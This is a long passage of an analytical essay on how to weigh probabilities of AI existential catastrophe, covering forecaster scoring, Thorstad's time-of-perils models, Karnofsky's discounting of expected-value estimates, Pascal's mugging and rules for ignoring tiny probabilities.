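The usual method of scoring forecasters also barely penalises errors of this kind. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 60 percent loses 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 points more than one who said 70 percent. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to events whose real chance is 1 in 10,000 loses only about 0.0001 points more per event, on average, than one who gives the correct chance. They could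 exaggerate about 700 rare risks a hundredfold and lose no more than the first forecaster did on one ordinary question. Someone can therefore be named a superforecaster without showing that they can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.01 percent risk.

### Can anyone be 99 percent sure that AI is safe?

Some people defend the 1 percent figure without any survey, by arguing that nobody can be more than 99 percent sure of anything so new and complicated, so the risk must be at least 1 percent. The most careful way to make this argument uses a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable*. The formula adds the risk if a safety argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed, weighting each by the probability of that case. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create something that would destroy the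 Earth. Physicists had calculated that the risk was negligible, but a calculation gives the right answer only if the theory is correct, the model fits the situation and nobody has made a slip. Ord and his colleagues point out that very good scientists sometimes get these things wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not contribute.

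To apply the formula to AI, suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI is perfectly safe and admits a 5 percent chance that it contains a flaw. If the risk would be 20 percent in that case, then

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1 percent. If the first term is greater than zero, the total is higher, so the sceptic cannot be more than 99 percent sure of safety.

The 5 percent is easy to accept, since most of us have been wrong about subtle things before, but the result depends just as much on the 20 percent.

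| Chance that the safety argument is flawed | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if it is then 5% | Total if it is then 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 10% |

In the bottom left-hand corner, a sceptic gives their own argument only a 50 percent chance of being sound and can still be 99.95 percent sure of safety. Doubt about an argument for safety is not in itself a reason to expect disaster. If a physicist had found an arithmetical mistake in the collider calculation, people would have fallen back on whatever else they knew, such as the fact that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. They should not have concluded that switching the machine on carried a 20 percent chance of destroying the Earth. If we assigned that chance to every new invention whose safety case failed, we would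 have to consider ourselves extremely lucky to have survived the last two centuries.

So the 20 percent needs its own argument, and for AI there is one. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, for example, are reasons to think that capable systems might seek power when nobody intended it. Someone who finds those reasons fairly convincing, and has set them aside only because of the safety argument, should expect a substantial risk if that argument fails. Someone who never found them convincing can reasonably estimate a much lower risk in that case, and quoting Ord's 20 percent to them would only repeat the claim in dispute.

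We also can't take the figure directly from a survey. The AI researchers' median of 5 percent is their estimate of the total risk, which already accounts for any reassuring arguments they accept. Their estimate should be higher if they assumed those arguments fail, but none of the surveys described here included that question.

A sceptic can also have more than one argument for safety. If two arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent. The total risk then falls to 0.05 percent, even if the risk when both arguments fail is 20 percent. Ord and his colleagues recommend this kind of backup. With AI, the arguments often share an assumption, so their flaws are not independent. "Developers will notice dangerous behaviour in testing" and "governments will step in after the first serious accident" both assume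 that a dangerous system would show itself before it was too late.

The formula applies equally to people who are nearly certain of doom. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument for doom is flawed, and humanity would then have an 80 percent chance of surviving, the risk is at most 96 percent. That small correction would not change what anyone ought to do. For a sceptic, however, the same 5 percent chance of error can turn a risk of nearly zero into one that justifies enormous spending, so it matters much more whether the sceptic has correctly estimated the chance of catastrophe if their argument is flawed.

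### Too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers at all. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways of estimating a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of superintelligence, and comparisons such as one species driving out another are too loose to give a rate. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which in their view is mostly a feeling expressed as a number. They point to the wide disagreement among forecasters and the lack of any way to measure skill at judging rare events.

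Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political objection that a state owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts what they may do, and a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They recommend policies that would do some good across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The usual reply is that ignorance is not a reason to feel safe. Scott Alexander made this point in 2023 in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a response to the economist Tyler Cowen. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting an enormous alien spaceship on its way to Earth. We would have no past cases or theory to go on, and nobody would think that was a reason to relax.

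This seems to me a decisive answer to someone who treats an unknown risk as zero. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that a number nobody can defend should not decide whether a government restricts an industry. That could be true even if the danger is real. The spaceship example also gets much of its force from things we do know, since a visitor that can cross interstellar space could presumably destroy us. As with the 20 percent, the alarm comes from particular reasons to expect danger, not from uncertainty alone.

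But their own recommendation is less neutral than it looks. A policy that only lowers the risk of extinction will always fail if it has to be worth its cost even when that risk is negligible, however strong the reasons for worry. For such policies, the rule has the same effect as setting the probability at zero, which nobody can defend either. A government that declines to estimate the risk and carries on as before is still acting on an assumption about how large the risk is.

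However, the government may only need to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability of the policy it is considering, and for some policies the disagreement makes no difference. In the earlier example with invented costs, a fairly effective research grant was worthwhile at any risk above 0.023 percent. Every expert or superforecaster median in these studies is higher than that, including the sceptics' 0.12 percent. A worldwide halt had a break-even probability of 0.5 percent on the moderate estimate of its cost, which falls between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against the halt than against the grant, although neither policy would be worthwhile if the risk were 1 in 30 million, the public's answer.

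## When the stakes depend on the same doubts as the probability

In the formula peL > C, the loss L is an estimate, just as the probability p is, and a reason for doubting p is often a reason for changing L. People who argue about p(doom) usually don't question the size of the loss. Most of the calculations so far set L by counting people alive today. Many "even if" arguments count everyone who might ever live, which makes L so large that no ordinary discount to the probability seems to matter.

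### One percent of 10<sup>52</sup> lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom begins with a fairly cautious estimate. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at a time, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) then saves 100 million lives in expectation.

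He also gives a much larger estimate, 10<sup>52</sup> lives, for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs human minds as software. Because readers may doubt this one, he gives it only a 1 percent chance of being right, and he shrinks the cut in risk to a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>. The expected saving is

0.01 × 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

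(Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives. That is 10<sup>20</sup>, so he understates what his own figures give.)

The 1 percent is the only discount for doubt in Bostrom's calculation. The cut in risk is minute, but he assumes that somebody achieves it. The 1 percent is the chance that the universe has room for so many lives, not the chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, escapes others for long enough to fill that room. Bostrom also applies no discount for the possibility that those lives would be bad, or for doubt about the moral view that failing to create a life is a loss comparable to a death.

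### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate was the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks that later catastrophes change the result completely. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving the first century, a (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> chance of surviving the first two, and so on, so the future is worth

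v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r) / r.

The expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century if the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent a century, but 999 times if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which add up to v/r. The action therefore gains

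fr × v/r = fv.

The size of the risk cancels out. Halving a 20 percent risk prevents ten percentage points of risk, and survival is then worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century's value. Halving a 2 percent risk prevents only one point, but the gain is the same because survival is then worth fifty centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than v, the value of one century.

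Bostrom's cautious estimate implies ten million centuries with a billion lives in each. Under the same model, if the risk stays at 20 percent a century, humanity can expect about four of those centuries, and lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 50 lives instead of 100 million.

In this model, someone who says "the argument works even if the risk is only 1 percent" is right, because lowering r makes the disaster less likely but the future longer, and the two effects balance. This holds only if the sceptic's doubt applies to every century. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than people say, but expects the same later dangers as before, lowers p without raising L.

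The balance also depends on holding f fixed. An action that removes a fixed number of percentage points is less valuable when the risk is higher, because the future it protects is shorter. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk in every century is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent.

The risk is still important. If a century contains ten billion lives, removing 1 percent of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives. In *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to people alive today justify it, but he argues against the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than anything else.

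### Centuries that grow in value

Future centuries might be worth more than this one if they contain more people or better lives. Thorstad considers three patterns of growth in value. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a steady speed, because the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value.

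| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth raises every figure below the first row, but it raises the optimist's far more than the pessimist's, because the pessimist does not expect humanity to survive into the valuable centuries. Thorstad also doubts that growth will be so fast. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists neglecting population dynamics as one of the three. Birth rates have fallen below replacement as countries have become richer, so people may never fill the space available to them. In the discussion of Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that low fertility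 is unlikely to last, since groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He adds that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers differently in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare in a short time, so the stakes could be vast even if humanity is doomed in the long run. But the essay concedes that somebody who believes this may have more reason to hurry into space than to work on safety.

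### A short time of perils

Ord and many others who give high estimates of the risk believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which our technology is strong enough to destroy us and we have not yet learned to control it. They expect the risk to fall to a low level once that period is over, and to stay there.

Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let V<sub>safe</sub> be the value of the future after it ends. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

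fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>V<sub>safe</sub>.

The part before the plus sign is the action's gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The rest is the gain from making humanity more likely to reach safety. Thorstad calculates the total for an action that removes a tenth of a 20 percent risk.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
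|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(In the text of both versions, Thorstad credits the action with 160 centuries when the later risk is 0.1 percent. His formula gives 16, and 160 requires a later risk of 0.01 percent.)

So the stakes can still be astronomical if the danger is brief and the later risk is tiny. For an even chance of lasting the ten million centuries in Bostrom's cautious estimate, humanity would have to bring the average risk down to about one in 14 million per century, nearly three million times lower than 20 percent.

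This is in tension with the usual reason for thinking the risk is high now. Pessimists say new technology has given us unprecedented means of destroying ourselves. But our descendants will presumably have even more powerful technology, so by the same reasoning they should be in more danger. A pessimist needs a reason to expect safety to overtake technology soon, and Thorstad finds the usual ones too weak.

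One argument for a time of perils is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people whose safety their governments care about by at most 20. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will buy more safety, because they have more to lose and get less from extra consumption. Thorstad considers this one of the best such arguments, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, when pessimists are mainly worried about technology. It also assumes that societies will spend their money well, although each country would rather let others pay to protect the world. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over a century at one in ten thousand, compared with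 one in six for all existential risk. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

### Could AI end the danger?

Many people who worry about AI expect AI itself to end the time of perils. A superintelligence that shared our goals could detect engineered viruses, keep the peace and prevent anyone from building a hostile rival. If so, advancing technology would no longer be a reason to expect more danger, since the protection would advance too.

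Thorstad does not answer this argument in his papers. He sets it aside in a footnote, saying that it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address in a paper. This is reasonable in a general argument about existential risk, but it leaves a large gap when we apply his conclusion to AI. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will arrive within decades, and will then either destroy humanity or end the danger, already believes in the short dangerous period that his model requires.

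*Charting the precipice*, Bernard's (2023) report for Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that the argument may need. Five come from Carlsmith's report and are about how dangerous AI is now. The others include the claims that aligned AI will be able to deal with every other existential risk, that the long future will be good for animals as well as people, and that more happy lives make the world better. Bernard thinks it reasonable to give a low probability, possibly below 1 percent, to all the premises being true together. He also quotes a far more hopeful scholar, who considers a lasting state of safety more than 50 percent likely if civilisation survives.

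Bernard assigns no probabilities to his 18 premises, and he accepts that some may be unnecessary. That is just as well, because multiplying 18 probabilities together would risk the multiple-stage fallacy. The premises about present danger also already determine p, so anyone who has multiplied by p(doom) would count those premises twice by including them when estimating the chance that survival leads to a vast future.

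The stakes also depend on how humanity survives. Machines that spare us only because they are indifferent might do nothing about the next engineered plague. If a ban saves us instead, there is no superintelligence to guard against later dangers. Suppose a ban and a breakthrough in alignment would each lower this century's risk by one percentage point. If the risk after a ban stays at 20 percent a century, the ban gains 0.05 centuries. If aligned AI lowers the risk to 0.1 percent from the next century onwards, the breakthrough gains ten, or 200 times as much. (A ban might also give researchers the time they need to achieve that breakthrough, in which case it deserves some of the credit.)

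### A 1 percent chance of a vast future

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell also uses an "even if" argument to defend the astronomical stakes. Thorstad called the case for a time of perils "inconclusive" in one version of his paper and "probably false" in the other. Yetter-Chappell replies that neither verdict is enough, because even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

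The arithmetic supports him. Suppose we are 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent a century forever, and 1 percent sure that it will stay there for two centuries and then fall to one in ten million a century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160,000 in the second, so the expected gain is about 1,600 centuries. The second case would still account for half of the expected gain if its probability were only one in 1.6 million.

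Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that Yetter-Chappell has not justified the 1 percent probability. The hypothesis combines several strong claims, namely that the risk is now 10 or 20 percent a century, that it will soon fall quickly, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. Most detailed stories about the far future deserve tiny probabilities, because there are so many of them and they cannot all be true. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give it a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>.

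In the comments, Yetter-Chappell says that the time of carols is not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that the 1 percent figure was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. Another commenter suggests that the real disagreement is about whether the probability is below something like one in 10,000. Even at one in 10,000, the expected gain in the example would be 16 centuries, 160 times the action's gain if the danger never ends.

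Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" does not settle the question, and Thorstad's published argument relied on a much lower probability than those words suggest. But Thorstad is right that somebody has to give a reason for the 1 percent. People have offered serious reasons to expect powerful AI to make the world safer, which nobody has done for the carols, though those reasons do not yet justify expecting a million years without a single failure.

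Thorstad also warns against using the reply over and over. Each time a speaker says "give it 1 percent", the estimate loses two zeros. A dozen such discounts reduce Bostrom's 10<sup>30</sup> lives to a million, which is still a large number but no longer larger than everything else. But several of the doubts may have the same cause, so multiplying a separate discount for each could remove too many zeros. Mathers points out that estimates of the future population may also contain mistakes that make them too low, which a critic of longtermism has less reason to look for.

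### Multiplying two averages

People can make the same mistake without any of these models if they estimate a disaster's probability and size separately and then multiply them. Suppose Ana finds two views equally credible. On the gloomy view, technology will keep advancing faster than our ability to control it. The risk is 20 percent, but humanity has little future to lose, so the lives at stake are roughly the 8 billion people now alive. On the hopeful view, humanity is good at surviving. The risk is 0.1 percent, but 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake.

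| | Risk | Lives at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy view | 20% | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Hopeful view | 0.1% | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Average | 10.05% | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

Ana's expected loss is 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> lives, the average of the two figures in the last column. If she multiplies the average risk by the average stakes instead, she gets 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which is about a hundred times too high. She has combined the high risk from one view with the large future from the other, but neither view includes both.

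The general rule is

expected loss = (average p × average L) + covariance of p and L.

The covariance measures how much p and L rise and fall together. It is zero if they are independent and negative if, as here, less is at stake on the views where the risk is higher. In a debate, the mistake is easy to miss because the two numbers often come from different people. A speaker may take p(doom) from someone who thinks civilisation is fragile and the number of future lives from someone who expects it to last a billion years.

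Almost all of Ana's expected loss comes from the hopeful view, so if a sceptic persuades her to drop the gloomy view, her expected loss doubles even though her estimate of the risk falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

Averaging risk estimates can also make the future look less valuable than it should. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that when two estimates of the annual risk are equally credible, the lower one has much more influence on the expected value of the future. In Thorstad's model, a risk of 20 percent a century makes the future worth 4 centuries, and a risk of 0.1 percent makes it worth 999. If the two are equally likely, the future is worth about 500 centuries on average. Averaging the risks first gives 10.05 percent, which makes the future worth only about 9 centuries.

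When p and L rise together, as they easily could with AI, multiplying their averages gives too low an answer. A machine powerful enough to kill everyone might also be powerful enough to keep civilisation going for a billion years. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI becomes that powerful. If it does, the risk is 20 percent and 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake. If it doesn't, the risk is 0.1 percent and only 8 billion lives are at stake. His expected loss is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> lives, but multiplying the averages gives 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>, which is 67 times too low because it counts his doubt about powerful AI twice, once in the risk and once in the stakes.

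### Striking estimates deserve larger discounts

In all these examples, somebody fixes a probability, such as 1 percent, however large the claimed stakes become. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected to this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who believed that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

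Karnofsky begins by comparing two restaurants, one with three reviews that average 5 stars and another with 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second, because three good reviews could be luck. A beer-rating website deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Doing the same for the restaurants lowers the first to 3.97 and the second only to 4.70.

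He then applies the idea to estimates of how much good an action does. We start with a prior, which is what we believed about such actions before seeing the estimate, and take an average of the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose that past experience suggests an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, meaning that about two-thirds of actions have a value between −1 and 1. Somebody now claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. If both follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, each gets a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The adjusted value is

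(1 × 0 + (1/X<sup>2</sup>) × X) / (1 + 1/X<sup>2</sup>) = X / (X<sup>2</sup> + 1).

(Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the underlying formula at GiveWell's request.) Karnofsky contrasts this with the reply that even if the estimate has a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless, the action must still be worth at least 0.01 percent of X.

| Claimed value X | 0.01% of X | Adjusted value |
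|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The middle column rises with the claim because the 0.01 percent never changes. In the last column, the discount grows faster than the claim, so a more extravagant claim makes the action less valuable. That result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error always had a standard deviation of 3, the formula would divide every claim by ten, and the largest claim would still give the highest value.

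### The optimizer's curse

An estimate can need a discount even if it was as likely to be too high as too low, because people act on the estimates that look best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem for businesses and other organisations choosing between options. In an example quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will expect it to be worth 0.85 on average, but it will be worth 0. With a hundred such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5.

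Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky, and call it "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true values of the three options also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate now averages 1.20, but the option it describes is worth 0.60 on average. Since the prior and the estimates are equally precise, the adjustment halves every estimate, which brings 1.20 down to 0.60 and removes the disappointment. The same option still looks best, because all three estimates shrink by the same proportion. If some estimates were less precise than others, they would shrink more, and the ranking could change.

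Anyone who compares dozens of causes and chooses the one with the highest expected value is open to this curse. Estimates for the far future can be wrong by a factor of a billion, which isn't possible for malaria nets because those estimates rest on counts of deaths. The chosen cause is therefore likely to be one with a rough estimate, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

### Who chooses the prior?

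The right discount depends on the prior, and people can reasonably disagree about which prior to use. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value at least ten standard deviations above the average is about one in 10<sup>23</sup>. Anyone who starts with that prior has almost ruled out that one action matters vastly more than the rest, before hearing any argument about AI.

Karnofsky mentions that the method also works with a log-normal curve, which applies the same calculation to the logarithm of the value and makes very large values much less surprising. Suppose that actions typically differ from a value of 1 by a factor of ten in either direction, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of a hundred. On a scale of powers of ten, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate has one of 2, so the estimate gets a fifth of the weight. A claim of 10<sup>6</sup>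 then has an adjusted median of 10<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 16, and an expected value of about 130, which is higher because a few actions are worth far more. A claim of 10<sup>10</sup> has an adjusted median of 100. The discount still grows with the claim, but extravagant claims no longer reduce the adjusted value as they did on the normal curve, where Karnofsky's formula turned a claim of a million into a millionth.

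Karnofsky admits that the prior is hard to justify. The beer website gives no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews, and he believes its rankings changed dramatically when it started adding fewer. He does not know whether to compare a charity that treats intestinal worms with other deworming charities, other health charities or charities in general. He also says he trusts his intuitions more than the formula. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) criticises this remedy, which replaces the difficulty of judging a rough estimate with the difficulty of stating a prior.

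When there are many comparable cases, data from them can help set the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the spread of results across a group of options helps determine how far to adjust each result. An oil company could do this with data from several hundred past wells, but nobody has a comparable set of past attempts to prevent human extinction, with a record of how much good each one did.

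The adjustment therefore does not show that work on AI risk is worthless. But anyone who raises the stakes from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> lives and leaves the probability at 1 percent needs to explain why the probability should not fall by a factor of 10<sup>36</sup>, which would leave the expected value unchanged. Better evidence about the action also reduces the discount.

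## Decision rules other than expected value

Karnofsky's adjustment changes the numbers in an expected value calculation but keeps the rule of multiplying and adding them. Other people accept the numbers but dispute the rule. Some would ignore very small probabilities, which weakens any argument that relies on them. Others would give catastrophes more weight than expected value does, which makes caution easier to justify.

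### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager on God's existence, because a believer might gain an eternity in heaven. If that reward is infinite, even a tiny probability of it has a higher expected value than any finite reward. Ruling out infinite rewards does not avoid this kind of conclusion, because a tiny probability of a very large finite reward can also have a higher expected value than a smaller reward that is certain.

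In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow. Adding an arrow vastly increases the number of victims but makes the threat only slightly more complicated, so someone who gives complicated hypotheses lower probabilities will reduce this one's probability only slightly. They should hand over the money if they go by expected value.

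Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to repay Pascal generously tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Whenever Pascal says that repayment is too unlikely, the mugger raises the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal gives up the wallet, and the same reasoning would lead him to give in to the next mugger.

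The victim could reply that a stranger with such powers might just as easily kill the people if she does pay, but this works only if the two chances are exactly equal. Otherwise the difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still far outweighs the five dollars. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, the probability that you are one of them should shrink roughly in proportion as N grows, which cancels the growth in the stakes. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who followed this rule would have to keep doubting their own influence even with overwhelming evidence of it.

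A Pascal's mugging involves a very small probability as well as enormous stakes, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, though people sometimes use the term for any argument with enormous stakes. The general view behind paying the mugger is fanaticism, which says that for any probability above zero and any modest good, some payoff is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than having the modest good for certain. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also states the view for harms. For every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good or bad things can be is committed to both claims.

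### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The naturalist Buffon later set the cut-off at one in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed the same kind of rule, which he called Nicolausian discounting after Bernoulli.

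Buffon's cut-off of 0.01 percent is high, but 1 percent is still a hundred times higher. Someone could therefore refuse every Pascal's mugger and still give a 1 percent risk of extinction its full weight. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent would fall below the cut-off.

Monton argues that we only live once. If you could take the same gamble over and over, your average result would approach its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at minute odds. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that many people make moral decisions, and what matters is how the whole world does. This is a good answer for chances of one in a million, which a large population will sometimes win, but it doesn't help much with far smaller ones. If ten billion people each made a thousand separate bets at odds of 10<sup>-20</sup>, the chance that any of them won would be one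 in ten million.

A cut-off also goes wrong when small risks add up. Suppose a seat belt saves your life on one car journey in ten million. With a cut-off at one in a million, you would ignore the benefit on every journey, yet over 50,000 journeys the belt has about a 0.5 percent chance of saving you. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt as a way to reduce this overall risk. If that is right, the habit does not show that people would make a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance, which weakens Lewis's comparison with everyday precautions.

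The result can also depend on how finely somebody divides the possibilities. Suppose a 1 percent risk from AI consists of 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 0.001 percent. Each probability falls below Buffon's cut-off, so a person who considers the scenarios one at a time will ignore the entire risk.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a repair in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The decision-maker ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end whose combined probability is below the cut-off, except to break ties. The thousand catastrophes now sit together at the bad end with a combined probability of 1 percent, so they count. But the rule still treats probabilities just above and just below the cut-off very differently. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives that is a trillionth of a percent below the cut-off is no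 better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one life.

Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude a possibility stop caring how likely it is or how bad it would be. Somebody who dismissed a 0.005 percent risk of extinction would see no benefit in halving it, even for free, although that would save 200,000 lives in expectation.

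### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

Better cut-offs will not remove the difficulty entirely, because Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative to fanaticism has drawbacks. They imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving you ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of the previous chance, and keeps making offers in this pattern.

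| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 10<sup>5,000</sup> | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each exchange looks like an improvement, because it multiplies the reward by ten and takes away only a thousandth of the chance. If a second ticket is better than the first, and a third is better than the second, the third should be better than the first. If we apply this reasoning 50,000 times, the last ticket must be better than a guaranteed year, even though whoever holds it will almost certainly die that night.

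You can respond in three ways:

- You can be reckless, which is Beckstead and Thomas's word for something very close to fanaticism, and agree that the last ticket is best.
- You can be timid and refuse one of the exchanges, however many more years the devil adds.
- You can deny that "better than" carries over from one pair of tickets to the next.

This reasoning does not assume expected value, and it works just as well with lives saved as with years of life. Beckstead and Thomas focus on the choice between timidity and recklessness, and find both very uncomfortable.

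They test timidity with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a timid person thinks this raffle is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives. The raffle then changes in stages. At each stage, a win normally saves ten times as many lives as before, but the same one win in a hundred saves one life fewer than before. After a thousand stages, those unlucky wins save nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> lives. So the timid person must reject at least one stage, turning down a tenfold increase in the lives a win normally saves to avoid a small chance of saving one fewer.

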